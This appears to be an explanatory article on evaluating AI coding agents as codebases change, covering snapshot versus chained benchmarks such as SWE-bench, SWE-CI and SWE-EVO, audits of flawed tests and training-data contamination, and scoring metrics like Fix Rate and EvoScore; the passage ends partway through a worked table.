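# Evaluating AI coding agents over time as codebases change

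## What is being measured when a coding agent is tested over time?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a programming request. For example, when someone types "add an option that shows the total for each category", the agent reads the program's files, makes the change, runs the program, and tries again if the result is wrong. These agents now do a good deal of ordinary programming. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 proposed changes that five leading agents submitted to more than 61,000 software projects within six months.

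Most tests of coding agents are snapshot evaluations, in which the tester gives the agent one task on one fixed copy of a program, grades the result and discards it. A longitudinal evaluation follows the agent, or the program, through a series of changes in order. This is closer to ordinary use, where people keep the result and later requests build on it, but the results are harder to interpret because several things change at once.

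A coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot open a file. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, controls what text the model receives, and runs a loop. In each round, the model outputs a request for an action, such as running a test. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the conversation, then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which outputs the next request. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop as the core logic of Codex CLI, the version of the company's coding agent that runs in a terminal. Claude Code, OpenHands and SWE-agent are other harnesses.

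### A small program with five versions

Suppose a developer writes a command-line tool called tally, which people run by typing its name in a terminal. It reads a file of household expenses, with a date, a category and an amount on each line. Version 1 prints the total. Version 2 adds subtotals by category. Version 3 accepts foreign currencies and gets its exchange rates through a library, a package of code that other people write and maintain. Version 4 can print its results in a format that other programs read. Version 5 accepts refunds, which appear in the file as negative amounts.

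The developer keeps tally in a repository, a codebase with its recorded history of changes. Each entry in that history is a commit. A release is a version that the developer publishes for others to use, and there may be dozens of commits between one release and the next. The program also has a test suite, a set of small programs that run tally on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. One test from version 1 enters the amount 1,200.50 and checks that tally outputs the same number.

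Now an agent builds version 5. It rewrites the code that reads amounts so that it recognises the minus sign, but the new code stops at the comma and reads 1,200.50 as 1. Refunds work, but the old test fails. This is a regression, which means that a change has broken behaviour that worked before. If nobody repairs it, whoever builds version 6 starts with an inherited test failure, which is a test of an earlier step that already fails when the next step begins.

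### The SWE-bench protocol

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the pattern that most snapshot evaluations of repository work still follow. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. (A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review and accept.) They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue, meaning a written bug report or feature request, and that also changed the project's tests. After they had discarded those that would not install or run properly, 2,294 tasks remained. Each task goes like this:

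1. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository at the commit on which the developers built their own fix. It sees neither that fix nor the tests that came with it.
2. The model produces a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.
3. The grader takes a clean copy of the same commit, installs it with library versions that suit that release, and applies the developers' tests and then the model's patch.
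4. The grader runs the tests and compares the results with those from the developers' fix.
5. Before the next task, git, the program that records the repository's history, removes every change and restores the code to that task's own starting commit.

The comparison in the fourth step uses two lists of tests. To make these lists, Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the developers' fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they show whether a patch meets the new request. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they show whether a patch breaks something that already worked. A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

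In 2023, the best model on SWE-bench, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues when a search program chose the files for it to read. Those early models wrote patches from the text they were given, without tools to explore or run the code. Scores have since risen considerably. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark. The testing procedure has changed much less. Jin and colleagues reviewed the successors of SWE-bench and found that they all still give the model one issue at a time, with a clean copy of the code and a fresh conversation.

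To test an agent on version 5 of tally, the protocol would give it the developer's own version 4. The test on version 6 would then start from the developer's version 5, without any changes the agent had made to the code that reads amounts.

### Older ideas about software and change

The reset matters because changes to a program depend on one another, as software engineers have argued since the 1970s. Three of their ideas recur in the research on coding agents.

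The oldest is a set of "laws" of software evolution. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied OS/360, an IBM operating system that had more than twenty releases in about twelve years. Under their law of continuing change, a system in use keeps changing until it becomes cheaper to freeze it and build a new one. Under the law of increasing entropy, its structure decays unless someone works specifically to maintain it. Under the third law, its growth looks erratic from one release to the next but follows a smooth trend over many. The evidence was thin, because the model rested on 21 sets of observations, and Belady and Lehman called their measure of complexity, the share of modules that a release touched, "clearly inadequate". By 1997 there were eight laws. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, apply them to "E-type"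 programs, which address some problem in the real world, and claim only that new data from a financial transaction system did not contradict the laws. Several of the eight describe organisations of people and may not apply to agents. We can still ask, based on the entropy law, whether an agent will do upkeep that nobody asked it to do.

*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) gives two causes for the decline of old programs. One is "lack of movement", where a program is not updated as users come to expect more. Parnas's first product, from 1960, would still have done its job perfectly in 1994 on the right computer, but nobody would have used it. The other is "ignorant surgery", where people change a program without understanding its original design. Maintainers then have to know both the design rules and the exceptions to them, and after enough such changes nobody understands the program. The program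 also grows, because adding new code is easier than modifying old code, and each change takes longer and is more likely to introduce a fault. A coding agent that starts every task with an empty conversation is in a similar position to the people who make these changes, unless the code and its documentation make the design clear.

Technical debt is the extra work that a quick or poor change adds to later changes. The metaphor comes from Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds development if the programmers repay it soon with a rewrite. Until they do, the time they spend on the not-quite-right code is the interest. Cunningham meant immature code, but later writers extended the term to many other shortcuts, as *Managing Technical Debt* notes. If the agent that built version 2 of tally copied the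 code for reading amounts instead of sharing it, every test would pass, but the agent that adds refunds would have to find and change both copies. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, call this code debt and distinguish it from inherited test failures. Writing better code reduces code debt, but someone has to notice the broken test and fix it to resolve an inherited failure.

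### Five things that can change

If an agent does worse on version 5 of tally than it did on version 1, the cause could be the requirements, the code it inherited, outside libraries and languages, the context it has accumulated, or the agent itself. All of these are fixed within a single SWE-bench task. Longitudinal tests, and some snapshot tests with a date attached, vary one or more of them.

Software requirements change as users ask for new features, and a new request can contradict an old assumption. For example, adding refunds contradicts the assumption that every expense is positive. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents 36 problems whose specifications change over 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent extends its own earlier solution and chooses the program's internal structure, which the specification doesn't prescribe.

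*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out the requirements again in every round. Each task starts from an old commit of a real project and sets a later commit as the goal. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the tests that still fail and writes at most five requirements, a "programmer" agent implements them, and the tests run again. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. If c₀ is the starting code and g is the goal, a snapshot evaluation fixes the requirement once, as r = require(c₀, g). In SWE-CI, the requirement in round i is rᵢ = require(cᵢ, g), and the programmer turns the current code cᵢ into cᵢ₊₁ by implementing rᵢ. A poor decision in round 3 therefore changes the requirements the architect writes in round 4. The original 100 tasks span an average of 233 days and 71 commits of project history, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a larger published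 release of 226 tasks.

In both benchmarks, the inherited code changes along with the requirements. A bad result late in the series may come from a hard request or from poor inherited code, and readers cannot distinguish the two from the score alone.

Pan and colleagues built their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, to separate them. It consists of 100 chains from 50 Python repositories. A chain is an ordered series of tasks, called steps, on one codebase, and each of these chains has three steps. The agent attempts every step after the first twice, with the same instruction and tests. One attempt starts from developer history, which contains the human developers' original changes, and the other starts from agent history, which contains the agent's own. For tally, this would mean building version 5 once on the developer's version 4 and once on the agent's. Since the request is identical, a consistent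 difference between the two attempts measures the effect of the inherited code.

A later commit may deliberately undo behaviour that an earlier test checks. To account for this, Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' patches in order and required the tests for the current step and all earlier steps to pass after each patch. Where a patch changed behaviour on purpose, they retired the old tests for that behaviour from that point on. If one of the remaining earlier tests fails during an agent's run, the agent's code broke it.

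Libraries and languages change without anyone touching the repository. If a new version of the exchange-rate library renames a function, tally fails with that version even though its own code hasn't changed. SWE-CI deliberately excludes this kind of change by using only stretches of history in which a project's dependencies stay the same. Other tests focus on it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) gives the model a problem, some starter code and the library version it must use, then runs hidden tests on the result. VersiCode covers 2,207 versions of 300 libraries, according to the summary in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026). A model may remember an old version from its training data, so *Generative Compilation* (2026) uses changes made after that data ends. Its test set, UpdatedAPI, began with the 100 most downloaded Rust packages that had published a significant new version in the previous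 six months. The final set has 30 single-file projects in which the model must fill in functions that depend on the changed parts. None of these tests follows one codebase through a series of upgrades.

Accumulated context is what an agent carries over from earlier work besides the code, such as the conversation, summaries, notes and stored memories. An agent may start version 5 of tally with the full transcript of its work on the first four, or with nothing. To isolate this factor, Jin and colleagues run 100 chains of real bug fixes, 304 fixes in all, in three modes. In "Oracle" mode, each step starts from developer history with a fresh conversation. "Seq" changes the inherited code by starting each step from agent history, but keeps the fresh conversation. "Seq+Mem" also starts from agent history but carries the conversation over, so it differs from Seq in the transcript. The two factors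 are not perfectly separated, because an agent that remembers its earlier attempts will also write different code, which it then inherits in later steps.

The agent changes too. Companies replace their models every few months and update their harnesses far more often. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Some updates install automatically. Most comparisons hold the harness fixed and vary the model, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that leaves out vague or untestable tasks. Each task used a fixed snapshot of a codebase, so only the harness changed. A team that tracks its agent's success rate over several months without recording which releases it ran may mistake the effect of a harness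 change for that of a codebase change, or attribute both to the model.

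## What does a one-off benchmark score leave out?

A one-off benchmark score records whether a patch passes a set of tests. It leaves out how easy the program will be to change afterwards, which depends on design choices that the tests do not check.

### Two patches with the same score

Suppose two agents each build version 4 of tally, which adds a machine-readable output format. The existing code calculates and prints each subtotal in the same few lines. Agent A leaves that code alone. Its patch runs the ordinary printed report, splits each line of its output at the last space, and copies the pieces into the new format. Agent B moves the arithmetic into a separate function that both the printed report and the new format use. Both patches pass every test, so a snapshot evaluation gives them the same score.

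The developer then asks for version 5, which adds refunds, and wants the printed report to show negative subtotals in brackets, as accountants do. In B's program this means changing the line that prints the number. In A's program the same change also puts "(20.00)" into the file for other programs, which need -20.00. Whoever builds version 5 on A's code has to notice this and either make the line-cutting code handle brackets or do the reorganisation that A skipped. A snapshot test of version 5, which starts from the developer's version 4, would miss the problem too.

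In the notation of Chen and colleagues, a snapshot evaluation tests only c₁, the code after the agent's first change. Two versions of c₁ that pass the same tests therefore get the same score. In an evolving test, the agent must then modify c₁ to meet a new requirement, r₁ = require(c₁, g), which depends partly on c₁.

For A and B, only the code to be modified makes a difference. Since require measures what is missing by the tests, and both programs pass the same ones, both agents get the same next requirement. They have to carry it out on different code, and this is where A's shortcut costs something. (In SWE-CI itself the architect agent reads the source code as well as the test results, so the two written requirements might differ a little.)

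An evolving test won't always expose a shortcut, though. If version 5 had added a new currency without changing the printed report, A and B would still look equal. A strong agent might also repair A's design while making the change and pass every test, so the shortcut's effect would appear only as extra time and tokens.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used snapshot benchmark, are now close to the maximum. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 96.0 percent. OpenAI created the 500-task benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers check each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

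One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The most common flaw was a test that requires a detail the issue never mentions. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The issue doesn't give that name, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. Other tests check features that the issue doesn't describe. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes one issue, but its tests cover all three that the developers fixed in the same pull request.

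The other reason was that the models' training data contained the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. This helps most where the tests unfairly require a detail that the problem statement leaves out, because a model that can reproduce the fix can also supply that detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the issue did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, a web framework, had added that parameter around version 4.1.

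These figures make the newest scores look odd. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that scores 96.2 percent fails only 19 of 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 63 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the missing details from the conventions of the surrounding code, but it probably memorized many of them from the published fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the whole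 benchmark. An incomplete fix that passes inflates a snapshot score once, but in a chain of tasks the agent would have to build the next step on it.

The faults that the two audits found are in the tests and the public sources of the tasks. A longitudinal benchmark that takes its tests from old pull requests can have the same faults, so neither audit shows that snapshots are the wrong design.

### What maintainers would merge

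Chen and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that only long-term evolution can reveal whether an agent writes maintainable code. An experienced maintainer who read the two patches for tally would probably see which one was going to cause trouble.

The research organisation METR (2026) tried this kind of review on a larger scale. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and asked them to review 296 patches by five models as they would any pull request. All but 31 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure to account for variation in reviewers' decisions.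 For example, if maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Not all of this difference concerns design. The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. In the first two cases, the patch already had a fault that the tests missed. Poor quality, which includes wordy code and code that ignores the project's standards, is closer to what a snapshot is not meant to measure. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed, but many attempts moved from failing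 the tests to passing them with poor code, which counted as progress on the benchmark.

METR draws limited conclusions from this. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might resolve many of the complaints about quality. The reviewers worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, several generations behind the models that now score 96 percent. METR also found signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

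A review of this kind adds a human judge but still assesses the code at a single point in time. The maintainers predicted which patches would be a burden, but nobody tested those predictions by building the next feature on the patches and measuring how much harder it was.

### Whole releases in one task

Larger tasks can also make a benchmark more like real development. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) turns the step from one release to the next into a single task. The agent receives the older version of a program, the release notes for the newer one, and the text of any issues and pull requests that the notes link to, and has to implement all the changes in one go. The benchmark has 48 tasks from seven Python projects. On average, the developers' own changes covered 611 lines in 21 files, and 874 tests check each task's result.

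GPT-5.2 solved 22.9 percent of the SWE-EVO tasks, compared with 72.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Task size is not the only difference between the two figures, because SWE-EVO used the SWE-agent harness and SWE-bench Verified used a simpler one with only a command line. The harness made a large difference for some models. GLM-4.7 scored 39.6 percent on SWE-EVO with SWE-agent and 4.2 percent with OpenHands. Those scores appear in the paper's results table, although its abstract gives 25 percent, by GPT-5.4, as the best result. Chance also affects the scores because there are so few tasks. Le and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 39 percent for a score of 25 percent.

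An agent that implements most of a release and misses one item gets nothing under the usual rule. Le and colleagues therefore added a measure of partial progress, the Fix Rate. For task i, with fail-to-pass tests Fᵢ and pass-to-pass tests Pᵢ:

- Fix Rate(i) = (number of tests in Fᵢ that pass) / (number of tests in Fᵢ), if every test in Pᵢ passes
- Fix Rate(i) = 0, if any test in Pᵢ fails

The overall Fix Rate is the average score over all tasks. An agent that makes 60 of 80 new tests pass and breaks nothing scores 0.75. If it also breaks one old test out of several hundred, it scores 0. GPT-5.4 has a Fix Rate of about 34 percent, of which 25 points come from the tasks it solved completely. The remaining 9 points come from partial credit on the other three quarters of the tasks, an average of about 12 percent per task. The Fix Rate doesn't show whether that average is low because few new tests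 passed or because regressions reduced scores to 0. The formula also weights all tests equally and, as Le and colleagues note, does not measure maintainability.

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses larger tasks and a more lenient measure. It has 115 version upgrades from 17 projects in five programming languages. The median upgrade changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files. The instructions divide each upgrade into parts, usually about five, each with its own tests and a weight for its complexity. A task counts as resolved if every part passes. The Completion Score is the weighted share of parts that pass, averaged over all tasks, with no separate penalty for regressions. In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, resolved 39.1 percent of the tasks and had a Completion Score of 0.69. Success fell as the upgrades grew, with Claude's rate dropping from 48 percent on the upgrades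 that touched the fewest files to 19 percent on those that touched the most.

Current agents can probably do better than the ones Xu and colleagues tested. Their tests did not include Claude Opus 5, which scores 75.3 percent on NL2Repo-Bench, where agents write a whole repository from a description. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists GPT-5.5 at 45.1 percent on the same benchmark.

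The low scores on whole releases could result from the size of the tasks alone, so they don't by themselves show that agents struggle as a codebase evolves. If success on each issue were independent, an agent that solves 72.8 percent of single issues would fully solve 28 percent of tasks that combine four issues (0.728⁴) and 20 percent of tasks that combine five (0.728⁵). GPT-5.2's result on SWE-EVO lies between these two figures. The comparison is rough because real releases are not bundles of independent issues, but it shows that a large drop can occur without any damage from earlier work. Le and colleagues also found that the hardest tasks involved larger releases. The tasks that no agent solved linked to 14.8 pull requests on average, compared with 1.7 for the easiest tasks.

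Within one of these tasks, an agent builds on code it wrote an hour earlier. But it has the full list of requirements from the start, so it can plan a design that suits them all and rewrite anything before grading. By contrast, the agent that took the shortcut in version 4 of tally had not been told that a later version would need brackets. When a SWE-EVO or RoadmapBench task ends, the harness discards the agent's code, and the next task starts from the developers' version.

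Le and colleagues considered giving the agent one pull request at a time, but rejected this because they thought it would be closer to repeated repair of single issues. That is true if each step starts from the developers' code. But an agent that starts each step from its own code has to deal with its earlier decisions, which neither SWE-bench nor SWE-EVO tests.

### Do snapshots still rank agents correctly?

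Snapshot tests can run hundreds of tasks at once, because no task has to wait for another to finish. Every agent also gets the same request on the same code, so a difference in results reflects the agents and some luck. In an evolving test, the agents work on different codebases after the first round, and in SWE-CI they also get different requirements. Evolving tests also take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used more than 10 billion tokens to evaluate 20 models. If both kinds of test rank agents in the same order, someone who only wants to choose an agent could use a snapshot test.

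There seems to be no published figure for how closely model rankings from snapshot and chained benchmarks agree. The nearest evidence compares benchmarks with different task sizes. Le and colleagues list scores for 15 models on both SWE-EVO and SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation calculated from those scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, is 0.79 with SWE-agent and 0.64 with OpenHands. Models that do well on single issues therefore tend to do well on whole releases. But these models range from 22 to 73 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and models that far apart are much easier to rank than the close rivals people usually choose between.

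SWE-bench Verified can hardly rank agents with similar scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined 254 published submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards. On the Verified leaderboard, the top two entries had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The researchers compared each pair of neighbouring entries in the top thirty, using a test that counts only the tasks that one entry solved and the other did not. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. A change of harness can also shift a score by more than the gap between first and thirtieth place. That gap was 8.8 points, while changing the harness moved a single model's score by as much as 29.8 points. Using more tasks helps. On the larger Test version of the benchmark, the same method found significant differences in 14 of 23 pairs.

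Harder benchmarks can also separate models that score about the same on an easier one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are 0.2 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports that Claude Opus 5 leads by 14.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 18.5 on NL2Repo-Bench. All three are snapshot benchmarks, so a harder snapshot can help rank models without a chain of tasks.

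SWE-CI gives the most direct sign that change over time affects how models rank. When Chen and colleagues gave later rounds more weight in the score, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell and the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. The Claude models stayed near the top under every weighting because their lead was large. Chen and colleagues suspect that differences in how the companies train their models explain these shifts, but they did not test this.

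## How can performance over many versions be scored?

Evaluators can score an agent's run through successive versions of a program in several common ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same run. The model rankings in SWE-CI changed when later rounds counted for more, so the choice of formula can determine which agent ranks higher.

### Six scores for one run

Suppose an agent builds all five versions of tally, extending its own code each time. Versions 1 and 2 go well. While adding foreign currencies in version 3, the agent makes a change that causes the old test that enters 1,200.50 to fail. It doesn't notice, and builds version 4 on the broken code. For version 5 it rewrites the code that reads amounts, and the old test happens to pass again. Each version passes the tests for its own request.

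| Metric | Calculation | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps solved on their own tests | Steps that pass the tests for their own request, out of all steps | 5 of 5 |
| Steps solved with all earlier tests passing | Steps after which the new tests and all earlier ones pass, out of all steps | 3 of 5 |
| Consecutive steps held from the start | Steps solved in this stricter sense before the first failure | 2 |
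| Whole chain solved, judged at every step | Yes if every step is solved in the stricter sense | No |
| Whole chain solved, judged at the end | Yes if the final program passes the tests of all steps | Yes |
| Zero regression | Yes if no passing test ever breaks | No |

Yes-or-no results for individual chains can be combined into percentages. The whole-chain solve rate is the percentage of chains in which the agent solves every step, and the zero-regression rate is the percentage in which it never breaks a passing test.

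A single mistake made this agent fail two steps under the stricter count, because the old test was still failing after version 4. That is a fair way to judge whether the developer could have released version 4, but it is misleading as a count of the agent's mistakes.

Even the simplest metric depends on which tests are used to score each step. Under the SWE-bench rule, a step must also pass its pass-to-pass tests. In a chain, these can include tests written for earlier steps, so an inherited failure also counts against the new step. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests each, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) instead count a failing test only against the request at which it began to fail.

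The metrics also differ in real results. Pan and colleagues ran the OpenHands harness with GPT-5.6-Luna on their 100 three-step chains. Starting from its own earlier code, the agent passed the new step's tests on 51 percent of the later steps, but passed both those and all earlier tests on only 29 percent. It solved 24 percent of whole chains and an average of 1.05 consecutive steps from the start.

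The mean number of steps held also helps show when the chains failed. It equals the share of chains that hold step 1, plus the share that hold steps 1 and 2, and so on to the end. Here 52 chains held the first step and 24 held all three, so 29 must have held the first two (0.52 + 0.29 + 0.24 = 1.05). Most of the losses therefore came early, and 24 of the 29 chains still intact after two steps also held the third.

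It makes sense to judge a chain at every step if people use the versions in between, and only at the end if they don't. Claude Opus 5.5 finished 66.7 percent of Cuadron and Gupta's chains with every test passing, but only 55.8 percent without a missed request or a broken test along the way. The choice can also change how models rank. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GLM-5.3-Flash on the final program (53.2 to 51.1 percent) but lower when every step counted (38.7 to 40.9 percent), though both gaps are well within the margin of error.

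A score based only on the last step can miss faults in the final program. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 73 features to build and extend in stages. In 69 of the 273 runs where the agent passed the tests for the last stage, the final code failed the tests for the whole feature.

A zero-regression rate should be paired with another metric, because an agent that changes nothing never breaks anything. Chen and colleagues found zero-regression rates below 25 percent for most of their 20 models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50 percent. Regression figures also depend on which runs are counted. In *FeatureArc*, 11.1 percent of all runs ended with a failure in the tests of existing behaviour, compared with 3.3 percent of runs in which the new feature worked. The 3.3 percent figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept a finished feature, and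 the 11.1 percent figure to someone who leaves an agent unsupervised.

When an agent attempts each chain of requests several times, it can be scored on the share of attempts that succeed or on the share of chains it solves at least once, and the two scores can rank models differently. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 large requests, with four attempts at each chain. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the whole chain in 17.8 percent of its attempts, against 10.1 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, but Gemini solved 27.5 percent of the chains at least once, against 24.6 percent for Fable. Fable looks like the better choice for someone who will run the agent once, while Gemini may suit someone who can run it four times and recognise the correct result.

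### Why a low whole-chain rate is not evidence of decay

If an agent solves each step with probability p, regardless of earlier results, it solves a whole chain of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 90 percent per step, it completes a ten-step chain only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35) and a twenty-step chain only 12 percent of the time. The mean number of steps it solves before its first failure or the end of the chain is p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p), or 5.9 for a ten-step chain. The agent's performance does not deteriorate in this example, since it is as likely to solve the tenth step as the first.

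Jin and colleagues' results show the same thing with real agents. In their Oracle mode, where every step starts from the developers' code, agents solved 58.9 percent of the individual bug fixes. Their chains have about three steps, so if the steps succeeded independently, agents would complete about 20 percent of chains (0.589³). They completed 20.0 percent, so four fifths of the chains failed even though no damage could pass from one step to the next.

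When the agents had to build on their own code, the share of individual fixes they solved fell to 36.5 percent, but the whole-chain rate fell only slightly, to 17.0 percent. One failed step fails the whole chain, so further failures in that chain cannot lower the rate. Almost all the extra failures must have occurred in chains that already had a failed step. The whole-chain rate can therefore be low without any decay, and can barely change even when there is a lot of decay.

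In practice, the steps in a chain are usually not independent. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8 percent of the steps in *Multi-step SWE*. If the steps were independent, it would solve about 1 percent of chains with the median length of eight steps and 6 percent of the shortest chains. It solved 18.5 percent of all chains because failures cluster. Across the nine models, agents passed 70.2 percent of the steps that followed a success and 14.1 percent of those that followed a failure. Either damage from the failed step or a mix of easy and hard chains could explain this difference.

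We can avoid assuming independence by measuring the success rate at each step only among chains that have not yet failed. Multiplying these rates gives the exact whole-chain rate. Cuadron and Gupta calculated how often these chains failed for the first time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate was about 2.8 percent per request. If that rate were constant, 57 percent of chains would get through 20 requests without a failure, and on the first attempt 56 percent did. The prediction was within three percentage points for all ten models, so Cuadron and Gupta conclude that a constant failure rate describes these results well.

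Such a match is only weak evidence that the rate was constant, because an average rate gives roughly the right total even when the rate is changing. GPT-6 Astra's rate of first failures doubled from 3.3 percent per request over the first five requests to 6.7 percent over the last five, yet the formula was only 2.9 points off. The rates for each quarter of the chain are more informative. For all ten models, the rate in the last quarter was at least as high as in the first.

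### Success by position, with a reset baseline

The obvious way to look for decay is to plot success against position in the chain and measure the slope, the average change in the success rate from one step to the next. There are three common versions of this plot, and they can slope differently:

- The share of chains with no failure so far can only fall. In *Multi-step SWE* it dropped from 34.9 percent in the first fifth of the chain to 9.0 percent in the last.
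- The share of all steps passed at each position can rise or fall. In the same runs it went from 40.7 to 27.8 percent.
- The success rate among chains with no earlier failure leaves out any damage from failed steps. Wang and colleagues found no downward trend in this rate, which ranged from 66.6 to 77.7 percent across later stages. But the chains that get that far without a failure are probably easier than average, which could hide a real decline.

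None of these slopes measures decay by itself, because later requests may simply be harder or easier than earlier ones. Measuring decay requires a reset baseline, in which the agent attempts the same steps starting from the developers' code. If R(k) is the success rate at position k with resets and S(k) is the rate without them, then R(k) − S(k) is how much building on its own earlier work lowers the agent's success rate. At position 1 both runs start from identical code, so the difference should be close to zero, and any gap gives a rough indication of how much chance affects the results. If the difference grows with k, the damage from earlier work is accumulating.

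For GPT-5.5, Jin and colleagues report the following rates on their three-step chains, averaged over three ways of managing the conversation:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With resets, R(k) | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| On the agent's own code, S(k) | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Difference in points | −1.3 | 29.9 | 47.7 |

The inherited code lowered success at position 3 by nearly 48 points. A test without the baseline would have shown only the 34-point fall in the second row, which understates the effect because the results with resets show that the later fixes were easier than the first.

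*SWE-Milestone* (2026) also runs its tasks both in sequence and separately, each from the developers' version. Zeng and colleagues leave this kind of baseline to future work, so the decline in their results could come from accumulated errors, harder steps or both.

### Normalised change and EvoScore

All the metrics so far treat a step as either solved or unsolved. A large change may take several rounds, and an agent that has most of it working should probably get some credit. The Fix Rate of Le and colleagues gives partial credit for a single task but drops to zero after any regression. SWE-CI instead counts tests after every round and lets losses offset gains.

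Let n(c) be the number of tests that pass on code c, out of a fixed set. As before, c₀ is the starting code and g is the goal. Chen and colleagues define the normalised change a(c) as:

- a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(g) − n(c₀)), if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)
- a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀), if n(c) < n(c₀)

A value of 1 means the agent has reached the goal, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means every test that passed at the start now fails. Gains are divided by the number of additional tests the target passes, and losses by the number the base passes, so a gain and a loss of the same size can change the score by different amounts. If the base passes 100 tests and the target 150, an agent that gains ten tests scores 0.2, while one that loses ten scores −0.1.

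EvoScore is a weighted average of the normalised change over all N rounds:

e = (γ¹a(c₁) + γ²a(c₂) + … + γᴺa(c_N)) / (γ¹ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

The factor γ (gamma) sets how much each round counts relative to the one before. At γ = 1 all rounds count equally, and at γ = 2 each round counts twice as much as the previous one.

Suppose two agents work on this codebase for four rounds. Agent A makes steady progress, while agent B starts fast and then loses ground.

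| Round | A: tests passed | A: a(c) | B: tests passed | B: a(c) | Weight at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.4 | 140 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 130 | 0.6 | 145 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 140 | 0.8 | 135 | 0.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 145 | 0.9 | 130 | 0.6 | 16 |

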